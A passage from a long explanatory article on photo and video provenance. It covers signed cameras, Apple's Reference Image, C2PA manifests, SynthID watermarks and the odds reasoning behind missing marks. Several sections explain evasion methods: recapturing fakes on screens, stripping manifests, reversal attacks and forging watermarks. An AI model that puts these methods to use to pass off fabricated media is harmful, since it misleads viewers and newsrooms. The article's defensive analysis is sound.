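If the crew had used a camera that signs video and the signed file had reached viewers intact, the hash would have matched and the certificate would have led back to a real manufacturer. A depth check would also have passed, because the camera had filmed a real street with real children in it. The first five steps of the ladder would have held, and a viewer who took the validator's result as proof that the rescue was real would have had more reason to believe in it than viewers had in 2014.

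A signed date would have helped a little by showing that the clip was filmed months before it went viral. Klevberg dated the filming to May in BuzzFeed News' *Norwegian Filmmakers Admit To Faking “Syrian Hero Boy” Video* (2014), while The Independent put it in the summer. The delay might have prompted questions, but people often publish war footage late for good reasons.

A signed location would have exposed the hoax at once by showing that the video was filmed in Malta, not Syria. This is the strongest case for provenance here, but it depends on the crew's cooperation. A crew that intended to deceive would have turned location recording off, and no viewer would have found that odd, since a real witness in a Syrian town would have had good reason to hide the filming position from snipers. The location would also have exposed only the false caption, not the staging. If Klevberg had filmed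 the same actors in Yabroud, an accurate location would have supported the story.

People who doubted the clip relied mostly on evidence from outside the picture. WITNESS says that Shaam's videos usually had Arabic titles and more context, whereas this one had an English title and gave no place, date or name. Many journalists examined the video frame by frame or looked for its origin, and the BBC settled the matter by reaching the people who had made it. By then the film had also damaged the credibility of genuine footage. Dozens of journalists and others signed an open letter of protest, and WITNESS expected the film to help Bashar al-Assad's government, which had long tried to discredit Syrian activists' recordings.

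### Fenton's cannonballs

When a picture is old, there may be nobody alive who could admit to staging it. In April 1855, during the Crimean War, the British photographer Roger Fenton photographed a bare valley near Sevastopol twice from the same position. In one picture, cannonballs lie beside an empty road, and in the other they are also scattered over the road. Susan Sontag wrote in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003) that Fenton had overseen the scattering, which would mean the more famous picture was staged.

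The filmmaker Errol Morris doubted that anyone could know which picture came first, and he spent months trying to find out. Small stones on the slope lie slightly further downhill in the picture with the cannonballs on the road, as they would if people had dislodged them while walking about between the two exposures. So the picture of the empty road came first.

A signing camera with a reliable clock would have established the order of Fenton's two photographs, but almost nothing else. The order suggests that somebody moved cannonballs onto the road. It doesn't show whether Fenton told them to, or whether he wanted to deceive people at home or show them how the road had looked under fire. Even the word "staged" doesn't quite fit, since the Russian guns had really fired into that valley. The dispute is about Fenton's intentions, which a camera could not have recorded.

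### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple's Reference Image, published in September (Apple, 2026), tries more thoroughly than earlier systems to secure the fourth step of the ladder, that a camera recorded this light. It starts from a problem that other makers had left open. A sensor's raw values are not yet a viewable picture. Software has to work out full colour from a mosaic of single-colour pixels (demosaicing), correct the lens's shading, adjust the tones and compress the result. Most systems sign the picture only after this processing, so an attacker can either feed false pixel data into the connection from the sensor or take over the phone's operating system and change the picture before it is signed. Signing the raw values instead would protect them but leave the viewer with nothing usable. In Apple's design, the phone therefore signs the raw data, which serves as the equivalent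 of a film negative, and a server develops it into a viewable picture.

The first stage happens in the camera. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains that each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. When the photographer switches to Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own firmware cannot modify the pixels, and it signs them immediately after capture. The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, separately signs a few values that come from outside the sensor, such as focal length and digital zoom boundaries. These values cannot alter the pixels. This design blocks the method Horshack used on the Nikon.

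The phone also has to establish when all this happened, and Apple does not rely on the phone's clock. The phone regularly asks Apple's time service for a signed token, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest one. Nobody could have had that token before the service issued it, so a negative that contains it must be newer than the token, much as a hostage photograph must be newer than the newspaper in the hostage's hands. After the shot, the phone requests a second token, which the service can issue only once the picture exists. If the service issued the tokens at $t_L$ and $t_U$, the capture time $t$ satisfies

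$$t_L \le t \le t_U .$$

According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), a phone without a connection can fetch the second token later. Going offline therefore widens the interval but doesn't make it false. If the government has cut off a city's internet, the interval could be days long. That would still show that a picture was new, but it might not show whether the picture was taken before or after a disputed order to fire.

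The advance here is the lower bound on when a picture was taken. Someone can add an ordinary C2PA time-stamp to a 2019 photograph today, but a lower bound of this morning rules out a photograph taken in 2019. That helps an editor at step 7 catch the recycled pictures that WITNESS described, unless somebody has shown the old picture on a screen and photographed it this morning.

The second stage begins only if the photographer asks for it. The phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers designed so that Apple cannot see the data they process. The servers check both signatures, confirm that the sensor and security chip belong to the same iPhone, and verify that approved software is handling the picture. They then develop the negative into a JPEG. Apple says that experts can examine the software to confirm that development doesn't alter the content (quoted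 in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). Apple's signing service signs the result with a combination of RSA-3072, a conventional algorithm, and ML-DSA-87, which should also withstand quantum computers. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so the photographer does not need a public credential.

The photographer gets an ordinary photo that anyone can edit and a Reference Image alongside it. If someone removes a soldier from the ordinary photo, the soldier still appears in the Reference Image. After development, the negative moves to the deleted photos, and the phone erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it.

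Apple also planned for the system to fail. During development, an AI model scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. Apple keeps the model's workings secret because a forger could use them for practice. Apple can revoke one picture, or every picture from a sensor whose output has drifted too far from what the hardware should produce, which is more precise than Nikon's blanket revocation. According to the passages from Apple in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026), Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture, and viewing devices check revocations against a list they already hold. This avoids the privacy objection that led C2PA to make revocation checks optional.

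This applies to still photos from the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) adds that the feature is unavailable in China and that iPhones in the European Union could not capture Reference Images at launch, though people there can view them.

### What "semantic authenticity" covers

Apple's main requirement, which it calls "semantic authenticity", is that "a reference image must faithfully show what the sensor captured" and that outsiders must be able to verify every transformation between the raw pixels and the finished picture. In the terms of the argument, this guarantees that the viewer sees $D$ and not something that software has substituted for it. It does not guarantee that the picture's message is true, although the word "semantic" could suggest that.

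Apple's wording is looser elsewhere. The post opens with the need for a photograph to prove "that something actually happened", and later describes the goal as confidence that the picture "corresponds to the scene that was actually photographed". If the camera faced a television showing a city square, the sensor captured the television faithfully and the Reference Image meets the definition, but a viewer who believes that the scene was a real square is wrong. The guarantee itself covers only what the design can deliver, which is a real photograph from a real iPhone sensor taken within a certain period. iClarified states that the feature cannot determine whether someone staged the scene.

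Gregory considers the approach the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. That is fair for the path from the sensor to the viewer's screen. But Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the fraud analysis checks for pictures of screens, as specialist capture apps have done for some time. InfoQ reported that developers raised the same objection on Hacker News and Reddit.

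### Recapture and depth sensing

Before cameras signed pictures, people spreading a fake photograph had no need to photograph it on a screen, because they could more easily post the file. This technique, called recapture, was mainly used to fool face-recognition systems. Signing gives forgers a reason to recapture a fake, because the new photograph gets a genuine signature. In *Scoop* (2025), Liu, Farrukh and colleagues erased a wallet from a photograph, showed the result on a television and photographed the television. The new picture looks natural, and a signing camera would sign it.

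One experiment tested whether people can tell original photographs from recaptures, which are photographs of a screen. Each of 43 students saw 16 pictures, half of them originals and half recaptures from a good television with its frame out of view. The students knew that some of the pictures were recaptures, but they classified only 50.15% correctly, which is no better than guessing. They were young adults at one university viewing the pictures on a laptop, and photo editors might do better. Ordinary readers, however, wouldn't be looking for recaptures.

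Software that looks for signs of AI generation also has trouble with recaptured pictures. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled detector results for re-digitised images, meaning images captured again by a second device. A detector called DRCT was 89.6% accurate overall but 64.3% accurate on re-digitised images. DIRE, which tries to reconstruct an image with a generative model and measures the error, dropped from 79.4% to 1.4%. One older method based on texture was slightly more accurate on re-digitised images than overall. Recapturing a fake can therefore give it a signature and hide it from many detectors at the same time.

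An obvious defence is to measure depth, because a television is flat. Many phones have a time-of-flight sensor, which emits light and calculates the distance to each part of the scene from the light that returns. But flatness alone proves little, because walls and floors are flat too. Scoop, a system built by Liu and colleagues, therefore compares the measured depth with how deep the scene appears in the picture. The phone stores the sensor's measurements with the picture, and a viewer's computer runs a model that estimates depth from the picture alone. The model finds depth in a picture of a street on a television, as people do. Where the picture appears deep but the sensor measured a flat surface, Scoop highlights the region in red for a person to examine.

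The team tested Scoop on 122 scenes, 78 of them recaptures made with three large televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard figures. They recorded each scene as a photograph and a ten-second video on two phones. Scoop detected 94.81% of the recaptures on an iPhone 14 Pro. On a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, which has a different type of depth sensor, it detected 74.03% and wrongly flagged 17.78% of the harmless scenes. The paper gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02%, but one mistake among the 44 harmless scenes would be about 2%, so the figure is probably a fraction printed as a percentage.

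If one signed picture in a thousand is a recapture, a false-alarm rate of 2% means about twenty false alarms for every recapture that Scoop catches. A newsroom that examines a few important pictures can tolerate that, but a platform that automatically labels millions cannot. Speed is also a bigger problem for the platform, because Scoop took 69 seconds on average to analyse an iPhone photograph. Coarser depth data cut the time to three seconds but raised the false-alarm rate to 17.78%.

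A determined attacker could get around Scoop in several ways. Its sensors reach about eight metres, so they cannot detect a large enough display placed further away. Liu and colleagues regard such displays as too expensive for most attackers. That is reasonable for a lone hoaxer but less so for a government, since film studios already shoot in front of wall-sized LED screens. Comparing expected with measured depth also fails for a picture of a flat object, such as a forged contract on a screen, because the screen is as flat as a real contract would be. Life-size models with the right shape could also match the expected depth, but the team did not test them.

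Other recapture checks are narrower. Screens can leave a moiré pattern, a faint ripple that appears when a display's grid interferes with a sensor's, and researchers have trained models to find it. Liu and colleagues point out that such models often need training on the particular type of display panel, and they don't help with prints or projections. A signed location can expose a recapture when the picture shows a recognisable place elsewhere, but GPS signals do not work indoors and cheap equipment can fake them.

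Depth sensing, moiré detection and Apple's fraud analysis, if it covers screens at all, help with step 5 but not with step 6.

### Several cameras and coded lighting

A second camera can also reveal a flat screen. When two cameras photograph the same flat surface from different positions, a single 3 × 3 matrix $H$ maps every point $x$ in one picture to the matching point $x'$ in the other: $x' \sim Hx$, where $\sim$ means "equal up to scale". No single matrix works for a real street, because a nearby lamp-post shifts more between the two views than the buildings behind it. The method needs no depth sensor and isn't limited to eight metres, but the cameras must be further apart for more distant scenes. A single moving video camera provides similar evidence.

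This works against a single screen in front of both cameras. But two people working together could each film a separate screen showing the same generated scene from matching angles. The protection at step 5 therefore depends on whether the photographers are independent, which signatures don't record. Independent photographers with different makes of camera also strengthen step 4, because a flaw like Nikon's would affect only one of them. Their pictures can also expose selective framing by showing what was outside the first frame.

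At step 6, extra cameras help less than one might expect, because film crews routinely shoot a scene from several angles, and ten signed recordings of the same actors would still show a staged event. The recordings would count against staging if they came from ten people who happened to be in the square, were strangers to one another, and could not have agreed on a story. An investigator has to establish that separately.

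Coded lighting places the signal in the scene itself. In 2025 Peter Michael and colleagues at Cornell University published a version called noise-coded illumination. A lamp flickers according to a secret pseudo-random sequence, too faintly for people to notice. Any camera in the room records the flicker, whether or not it signs anything. Someone who knows the sequence can search a video for it, as a detector searches an image for a watermark, and can recover a rough picture of the scene as that lamp lit it. Cutting thirty seconds out of a speech makes the sequence jump, and inserting a person leaves the code missing or wrong in that part of the picture.

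The organiser of a press conference could use this to protect the speaker against doctored clips, even those from cameras with no provenance system. It supports step 1 for files that nobody signed. It also helps with step 5, because a screen showing generated footage wouldn't reproduce the room's code, and with the time and place in step 7. But somebody has to install the lamps beforehand and keep the sequence secret, which rules out nearly every event that a passer-by films, and in daylight a lamp contributes little of the light. The organiser also controls the evidence, so a government could stage a surrender in its own hall, under its own coded lamps, and every frame of the recording would pass the test.

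## What an AI mark does and does not show

Suppose the newsroom runs its photograph of the square through Google's SynthID Detector, and the result is that the picture "was made or edited with Google AI". This wouldn't prove the picture was fabricated, though the government would say it did, because a genuine photograph would get the same result if somebody had used an AI tool to erase a drinks can from the pavement. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that a result doesn't reveal whether a picture was made or only edited with AI. Better wording would not help much, because the watermark lacks that information. According to *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, Google told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, which published the guide, that a watermark cannot show whether AI created a whole picture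 or modified an existing one.

### Generated, edited, materially altered, deceptive

People often use "AI-generated", "AI-edited", "materially altered" and "deceptive" interchangeably. A picture is AI-generated if a model produced all of it, and AI-edited if a model changed an existing picture. It is materially altered if a change, made with any tool, would change what a viewer concludes about the event. It is deceptive if somebody presents it in a way that misleads viewers. An AI mark records that somebody used a certain tool, so it can support a claim that a picture was AI-generated or AI-edited. It does not show whether a change was material or how anyone presented the picture.

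| Picture | AI-generated? | AI-edited? | Materially altered? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News photograph cleaned of grain by an AI program | No | Yes | Usually not | No |
| News photograph with a drinks can erased by AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Generated cartoon of a general riding a rubber duck, labelled as satire | Yes | No | There is no original to alter | Not while the label is there |
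| News photograph with a politician's face put on a soldier | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if presented as real |

Young and colleagues separate editorial edits, such as minor touch-ups, from material ones, such as removing a person or swapping a face, but concede that the line is hard to draw in practice. One difficulty is that whether an edit is material depends on the question being asked. Erasing a lamp-post doesn't matter if the question is whether soldiers fired, but it would matter to a court asking whether a bullet hit the lamp-post.

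Removing grain can change almost every pixel without changing a picture's meaning, but enhancement sometimes goes wrong. In April 2026 Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, posted a picture of himself and supporters in front of a digital billboard. Some signs had distorted writing and a few bodies seemed to merge, and at least two dozen social media users questioned whether the picture was real. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* compared it with agency photographs of the same press call, which showed a very similar scene with legible signs and a darker billboard. Swinney's party said it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, but did not say whether it had used AI. The event was real and the edit had an innocent purpose, but it damaged details that a viewer might rely on, such as faces.

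Satire can become deceptive without any change to the pixels, as when someone reposts the cartoon of the general without its label. The watermark stays the same. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* describes two altered versions of real photographs that another of the party's MPs had posted. In one, somebody had changed the supporters so that most appeared to be Asian. The other also had a sign reading "Reform Yookay welcomes clueless voters", which most readers would recognise as a joke, but an AI mark would be the same on both images.

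A face swap is not always deceptive. A film studio may replace a stunt performer's face with the actor's by agreement. Someone who removes a soldier from a photograph by hand, with an ordinary retouching brush, produces a materially altered and probably deceptive picture, but no AI mark applies to it.

### What the detectors report

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the Gemini app, says that a detected watermark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the file. For a video, Gemini lists the segments where it found the watermark, though the watermark may not span each whole segment. A very small edit may not leave a detectable watermark, so two photographers who make similar trivial edits can get different results.

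Some results are probably wrong. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Some of the denials may be mistaken, because photo apps can apply AI touch-ups without the user realising, as Young and colleagues note. But a politician whose picture is wrongly flagged has no easy way to prove it.

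Other errors seem to arise when a chatbot relays the result. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini gave contradictory SynthID results for the same video within one chat. The Intercept (2026) also got conflicting answers from Gemini about an altered photograph, posted on X by the White House, in which an activist appears to be crying. Gemini first reported signs of manipulation with Google's AI, but in a third test it reported that Google's AI had not made the picture. The change to the activist's face was material whether or not Google's AI made it.

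### How an accurate record can discredit an authentic photograph

A reversal attack uses marks to make authentic media look synthetic, or synthetic media look authentic, as when forgers pass off generated pictures as camera-made. Young and colleagues also work through an attack on an authentic picture, which is troubling because nobody has to forge anything.

The attacker opens a genuine photograph, such as the one of the square, in a generative AI tool and makes a trivial change, perhaps filling in a patch of empty pavement. The tool, as it should, adds a watermark and signs a manifest correctly recording that AI modified part of the picture. The attacker then posts this version. A checking tool that reads only the watermark will label the picture synthetic, AI-generated or modified, and the attacker can cite that independent tool as proof that the shooting never happened.

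The odds calculation for capture credentials works for AI marks too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of fabricated pictures of shootings have an AI mark and only 1% of genuine ones do. A mark then multiplies the odds of fabrication by 30. If phones start to clean up photographs with AI by default and 15% of genuine pictures have a mark, the multiplier drops to 2. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material, which would lower the multiplier. A mark is even weaker evidence against a photograph that a government wants to discredit, because the government can add the mark itself.

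Young and colleagues propose showing more of the record. Their example of a better checking tool displays a thumbnail of the original photograph and highlights the region that changed. A reader checking the newsroom's picture would see the soldiers and the crowd in the original and a box around a patch of pavement in the edited version, and could judge that the edit has no bearing on the shooting.

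This works only if the manifest reaches the reader. Social platforms usually strip the manifest but leave the watermark, so readers can often learn that AI was involved but not how much of the file it changed. Young and colleagues therefore ask platforms to preserve the record of where edits were made and let users download it. A checking tool could also use the watermark to fetch the manifest from a store. The result would have high confidence if the stored hash matches the file and low confidence if the platform has recompressed the file.

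The thumbnail also needs a trustworthy source. If the original came from a signing camera, the camera's manifest can be used to verify where the earlier version came from. The newsroom's other file, the phone video of the soldiers, has no signature, so if somebody made a trivial AI edit to it, the record could show what went into the AI tool but not where that input came from. The remedy therefore protects signed pictures better than the unsigned footage most witnesses produce.

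The remedy does not work against a cruder version of the attack, which leaves no edited region to highlight. The attacker gives the authentic photograph to a generator, asks for something similar, and publicises the detector's correct finding that the lookalike is synthetic. People who have seen both pictures may conclude that the original is fake too. Young and colleagues regard a digital signature on the original as the only trustworthy protection against such claims, which again leaves the phone video unprotected. A newsroom that holds the video can still publish it in full and show that the debunked copy is a different file.

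### Recording where AI changed a picture

C2PA's July 2026 paper shows how a manifest can record how much AI changed a file and where. The action entry for an edit includes a code for the kind of source. Separate codes identify a picture that a model generated entirely, one that generative AI augmented, corrected or enhanced, and one that combines several elements, at least one of them generated. Edits by a person have their own code. A tool that displays these codes can already give viewers more detail than "made or edited".

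The entry can also list regions of interest. A region can be a rectangle, circle or polygon in a photograph, a stretch of time in sound, or a passage of text in a document. In video it is often a shape combined with a time range. One of C2PA's examples records that AI replaced the face of "Speaker A" between 32.5 and 47.0 seconds, within a rectangle 30% of the frame's width and 45% of its height. A viewer learns that the change lasted 14.5 seconds and lay inside 13.5% of the picture, and can treat the rest of the speech separately.

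Region data is a good defence against the drinks-can attack if the reader sees it, but a region's size doesn't reliably show how important the edit is. Noise reduction covers the whole frame and usually changes nothing important, while a swapped face in a wide shot of the square might take up less than 1% of the picture. Descriptions of edits can also be too vague to show whether they matter. In another of C2PA's examples, a rectangle marks where AI removed "unwanted content", which was a tree. The same phrase could describe a drinks can or a gunman, so somebody still has to look at the earlier version and decide whether the difference matters.

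Signers also have a good deal of freedom. C2PA recommends recording regions, but a signer may leave them out when an editing tool doesn't work in clearly defined areas, and the paper describes itself as guidance for developers. The region is an assertion like any other, so a valid signature shows that the signer declared it and not that the rest of the picture stayed the same. An editor with full-size copies of both versions can check. If $x_p$ and $y_p$ are the brightness of pixel $p$ before and after the edit, the pixels that changed are those where

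$$|x_p-y_p|>\varepsilon ,$$

with $\varepsilon$ set just high enough to ignore the effects of recompression. Any such pixel outside the declared region needs an explanation. A thumbnail allows only a rough version of this test. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to a thumbnail 250 pixels wide, a unit badge 32 pixels across becomes two pixels, and nobody could tell from the thumbnail that an editor had replaced it.

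### When the signed record and the watermark disagree

A manifest and a watermark are separate systems, so one file can contain both with contradictory histories. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, from March 2026, tested how easily this happens. The researchers generated 500 images with the openly available model Stable Diffusion XL and prepared seven versions of each, for a total of 3,500 files. One version had no marks. Another had only a watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, with a 256-bit payload. A third had the watermark and a manifest that correctly recorded the image as AI-generated. The other four had the watermark and a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. One of those four had no other changes, while the other three had first gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

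The misleading manifests validated on every image, and the watermark stayed readable. Detection required 75% of the payload bits, and the detector recovered at least 90% from every damaged copy. When the researchers submitted one image to the public Content Credentials Verify website, the site identified it as AI-generated with the honest manifest but presented it as human-edited with the misleading one. The only warning was that the site didn't recognise the certificate, which the researchers had issued to themselves. Leaving the assertion about AI out of the misleading manifest didn't require breaking any cryptography.

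The proposed cross-check reads both marks and compares them. Let $V=1$ if the manifest validates, $D=1$ if it discloses AI generation, and $W=1$ if the detector finds an AI watermark. The check flags a contradiction when

$$V=1,\quad D=0,\quad W=1 .$$

It classified all 3,500 files correctly, including the 2,000 contradictory ones. The perfect score is less surprising given that the team had added both marks itself and the watermark survived every test, which made the comparison simple. With a weaker watermark, damage could push the detector's score below its threshold, leaving the misleading manifest as the only evidence. The team acknowledges this, and that it tested only one watermark and only still images.

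All the test images were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how the check treats a genuine photograph with an innocent AI edit. The rule looks for C2PA's code for wholly generated media. Applied literally, it could flag a record that correctly uses the separate code for AI-enhanced media, so a working version would have to accept every code that discloses AI use.

Checking tools now read both Content Credentials and SynthID more often than they did in March. OpenAI's public verification page looks for both in the same upload, and Gemini reports on both. But Google's help page explains the two results separately and gives no rule for when they conflict, so a reader who gets "edited by a person" from one and "Google AI detected" from the other has to resolve the contradiction without guidance.

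### Forged watermarks

The cross-check's term for the contradictory state, "authenticated fake", assumes that the watermark is accurate, but watermarks can be forged. Attackers can copy one from an AI-generated picture onto an authentic photograph, a reversal attack that doesn't require even a trivial edit. If somebody did this to the newsroom's signed photograph of the square, the cross-check would correctly detect a contradiction but misidentify its cause. A tool should therefore report that the marks disagree and leave the cause open.

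*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current research schemes resist forgery. SemBind, which ties the watermark to the picture's content to prevent forgery, still accepted up to 55.0% of forgeries placed on existing pictures and up to 46.2% of those built into newly generated ones. The paper's own scheme, Tripwire-WM, accepted none of the forgeries on existing pictures and at most 1.8% of those in newly generated ones, while still accepting at least 99% of genuine watermarked images. Tripwire-WM hides a coded description of the original picture inside the watermark. If the watermark is copied to a different picture, the description does not match, so the detector can report a forgery instead of merely finding no valid mark. That report tells the watermark's owner that somebody is attacking it.

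*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026), however, argues that attackers without access to the company's model face a basic limit on the quality of their forgeries, and that a detector can use the resulting distortions to spot them. This is more reassuring for an editor with a full-size file than for people who see a small, compressed copy on a phone. These studies tested research schemes, so their rates don't carry over to SynthID.

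People may also have honest reasons to put a false AI mark on a picture. BitMark is a watermark meant to help AI companies keep synthetic pictures out of their training data. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) shows that others can transfer it to unrelated images, including a photograph of a poison frog that the detector then classifies as AI-generated. The paper notes that photographers could use this to stop companies from training on their work. A newsroom might therefore receive a genuine picture with an AI mark that the photographer added.

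Tripwire-WM's results also depend on the forger being unable to query the detector, an assumption that public tools don't meet. Anyone who signs in can use Google's detector, and repeated queries can help an attacker refine a forgery. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public.

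## What a missing mark shows

The newsroom's other file, the phone video of soldiers firing into the crowd, has no mark. The government can call it fake because no camera signed it, while the protesters' supporters can call it real because Google's SynthID Detector returns "Watermark not detected". The file seems to support both sides because each is looking for a different mark.

Because cameras add capture credentials and generators add AI marks, people take a missing credential as a sign that a file is fake and a missing AI mark as a sign that it is authentic. Either inference can be sound under some conditions, but both are nearly worthless for the video, as a short calculation shows. The calculation depends on how marks go missing, because many files without a readable mark once had one, and some still have one that can't be read.

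### How a mark goes missing

| State | What happened | What a checking tool reports |
|---|---|---|
| Never added | The camera, program or generator doesn't add marks, or somebody switched the function off | Nothing found |
| Stripped | A platform or program discarded the mark in ordinary handling | Nothing found |
| Removed | Somebody took the mark out on purpose | Nothing found |
| Unreadable | The mark is there, but this tool can't read it | Nothing found, or an error |
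| Invalid | The file has a manifest that fails a check | An error or warning |
| Expired | The signer's certificate ran out and the manifest has no time-stamp | An error or warning |

When a file has no mark, a checking tool can't tell whether it never had one, a platform stripped it, or a person removed it. C2PA acknowledges that it offers no protection against the complete removal of a manifest. A signature reveals changes to the data it covers, but once the manifest is gone, there is nothing to compare the file with. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), forging a manifest is computationally infeasible under standard assumptions, but stripping the manifest removes the signed history.

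Plenty of honest people never add a mark. C2PA expects that signing tools won't run in pirated software, and warns that some makers may restrict them to newer devices. A malicious system can also leave out Content Credentials, as Paquin (2025) points out in *Where are you from*, which compares them to clothing labels.

Marks can also be lost by accident or removed on purpose. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) distinguishes between users who strip metadata to hide a file's origin and platforms that lose it when they re-encode uploads. People remove marks for different reasons. A forger deletes an AI mark, and a witness may delete a capture credential because it records where the witness was standing. Young and colleagues also list removal as a way to spread uncertainty about a file. For example, the government could strip the camera's manifest from the newsroom's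 signed photograph and circulate the copy as an unverified picture. C2PA advises programs not to delete a manifest unless they replace it with a link to a copy elsewhere. It concedes, citing a 2019 review of news sites, that many publishers, including the New York Times, were removing image metadata.

Sometimes the mark is present but the tool can't read it. Google's Gemini app supports only Content Credentials made under version 2.2 or later of the C2PA specification, and it doesn't fetch manifests from outside the file. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) dates version 2.2 to May 2025, so Gemini may reject the credential on a photograph signed by a Leica in 2024. According to Google's help page, Gemini recognises SynthID only in content from Google's own tools, although other companies now use the watermark. OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs,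 so the newsroom couldn't test its video there.

The public has no tool to read the marks of many generators. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (2026), a survey by the investigative outlet Indicator with WITNESS, covered thirteen companies. Seven had no dedicated public detector, although new laws in California and the EU had just come into force. Only one of the existing detectors identified every test image from its own company's generator.

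Unlike a file with no credential, a file with an invalid or expired one does have a manifest. C2PA says that an invalid manifest could mean tampering, "though this may not always be the case". The causes Google lists include a program that edited the file without updating the manifest and a bug that made an app write a malformed one. Expired certificates also cause failures, as the Arizona election office's image showed. An editor shouldn't treat such a failure as proof of forgery. It shouldn't count in the picture's favour either, because C2PA warns that nobody can attribute an invalid manifest to its supposed signer.

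A file can have a valid mark but lack its original one. In an example from C2PA's guidance, a citizen journalist signs a video of civil unrest. Years later, somebody strips the manifest, signs the video again and presents it as recent. A news producer who searches a manifest store with the video's watermark or fingerprint finds the original record, which has an earlier time-stamp. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because depositing a manifest in a store is optional. An editor with an unmarked file can also ask the sender for the original from the camera or phone. If the original has a manifest, the editor's copy lost it along the way.

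### How suspicious a missing capture credential should be

What an absence shows depends on how much more often fakes lack the mark than real recordings do:

$$\frac{P(\text{fake}\mid\text{no mark})}{P(\text{real}\mid\text{no mark})}=\frac{P(\text{no mark}\mid\text{fake})}{P(\text{no mark}\mid\text{real})}\times\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{real})}$$

This is the same odds calculation as for marks that are present. The multiplier, the first fraction on the right, is called the likelihood ratio. It raises the odds of fakery when it is above 1 and lowers them when it is below 1.

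Suppose, using invented figures, that a newsroom receives 1,000 files and 100 are fake, so each file has a 10% chance of being fake before anyone checks for marks. Suppose also that 5% of the real files carry a capture credential, but 0.1% of the fakes do, because forging one is hard. Then 855 real files and, on average, 99.9 fakes have no credential. The chance that a file without one is fake is 99.9 / (99.9 + 855), or about 10.5%, so the missing credential raises the chance by half a percentage point.

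| Real files with a credential | Real files without one, of 900 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an unsigned file is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 1.05 | About 10.5% |
| 60% | 360 | 2.5 | About 22% |
| 99%, in a closed feed | 9 | 100 | About 92% |

As more real files are signed, a missing signature becomes stronger evidence of a fake, but only slowly. When 60% of real files are signed, an unsigned file is about twice as likely to be fake as before, but nearly four out of five unsigned files are still real. A missing credential justifies strong suspicion only in a closed feed, where almost every genuine picture arrives with its credential intact.

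Reaching such a rate takes more than cameras that sign. If cameras sign a share $a$ of real photographs, and a share $s$ of those credentials survive the journey to the viewer, then

$$P(\text{no mark}\mid\text{real})=1-as .$$

If 10% of photographs are fake and none of the fakes carry credentials, the value of a missing credential depends on how many real photographs keep theirs. If cameras sign 60% of real photographs and every credential survives, a missing credential raises the chance that a photograph is fake from 10% to 22%. If only one credential in ten survives, 6% of real photographs arrive signed, and the chance rises to just 10.6%. On a platform that removes every credential, a missing one doesn't change the chance at all, even if every camera signs its pictures.

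The rate also has to be the one for people who might have filmed the event. If people in the country where the soldiers fired use older phones, only 5% of photographs from there might carry a credential, compared with 60% worldwide. The editor should then use 5%. Using the worldwide figure would double the suspicion of the video just because the person who filmed it had an older phone.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns evidence at the International Criminal Court, calls missing marks "ordinarily neutral", especially in older, reposted or conflict-zone material. Jia and colleagues make the point more generally: "Missing credentials leave origin unresolved." The calculation supports both statements for now, because adoption is low and marks are often stripped. A missing mark would become less neutral if adoption rose and stripping became less common.

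Adoption is hard to measure. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that most major camera manufacturers supported C2PA by late 2025. But a manufacturer counts as a supporter once a single model signs, and people keep cameras and phones for years. According to Young and colleagues, California will require makers of new capture devices sold there to let owners choose whether to add provenance data, starting in 2028. For an eyewitness's phone video, 5% looks much closer to the present rate than 60%, and may well be too high, since few phones sign video at all.

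### How reassuring a missing AI mark should be

Now suppose the newsroom runs 1,000 images, 100 of them AI-made, through a detector for AI marks. The detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other 900, so it finds no mark on about 899 of them. If 70% of the AI images keep a readable mark, it also finds no mark on the remaining 30. The chance that an image without a mark is AI-made is therefore about 3%, a useful reduction from 10%.

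If the 100 AI images are deliberate deceptions and only 5% of such images keep a mark, 95 will have no mark. The chance that an unmarked image is AI-generated then falls only to about 9.6%, so the editor learns almost nothing from the missing mark.

These answers differ because people who want to deceive choose their tools. A detection rate of 70% is an average over everything people make with AI, including birthday cards, advertisements and cartoons that nobody wants to pass off as real. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI images are harmless and 100 are deceptive, and that 695 of the harmless ones and five of the deceptive ones are marked. The detector finds the 700 marked images, so its maker can truthfully report a rate of 70%, but the detector misses 95 of the 100 deceptive images.

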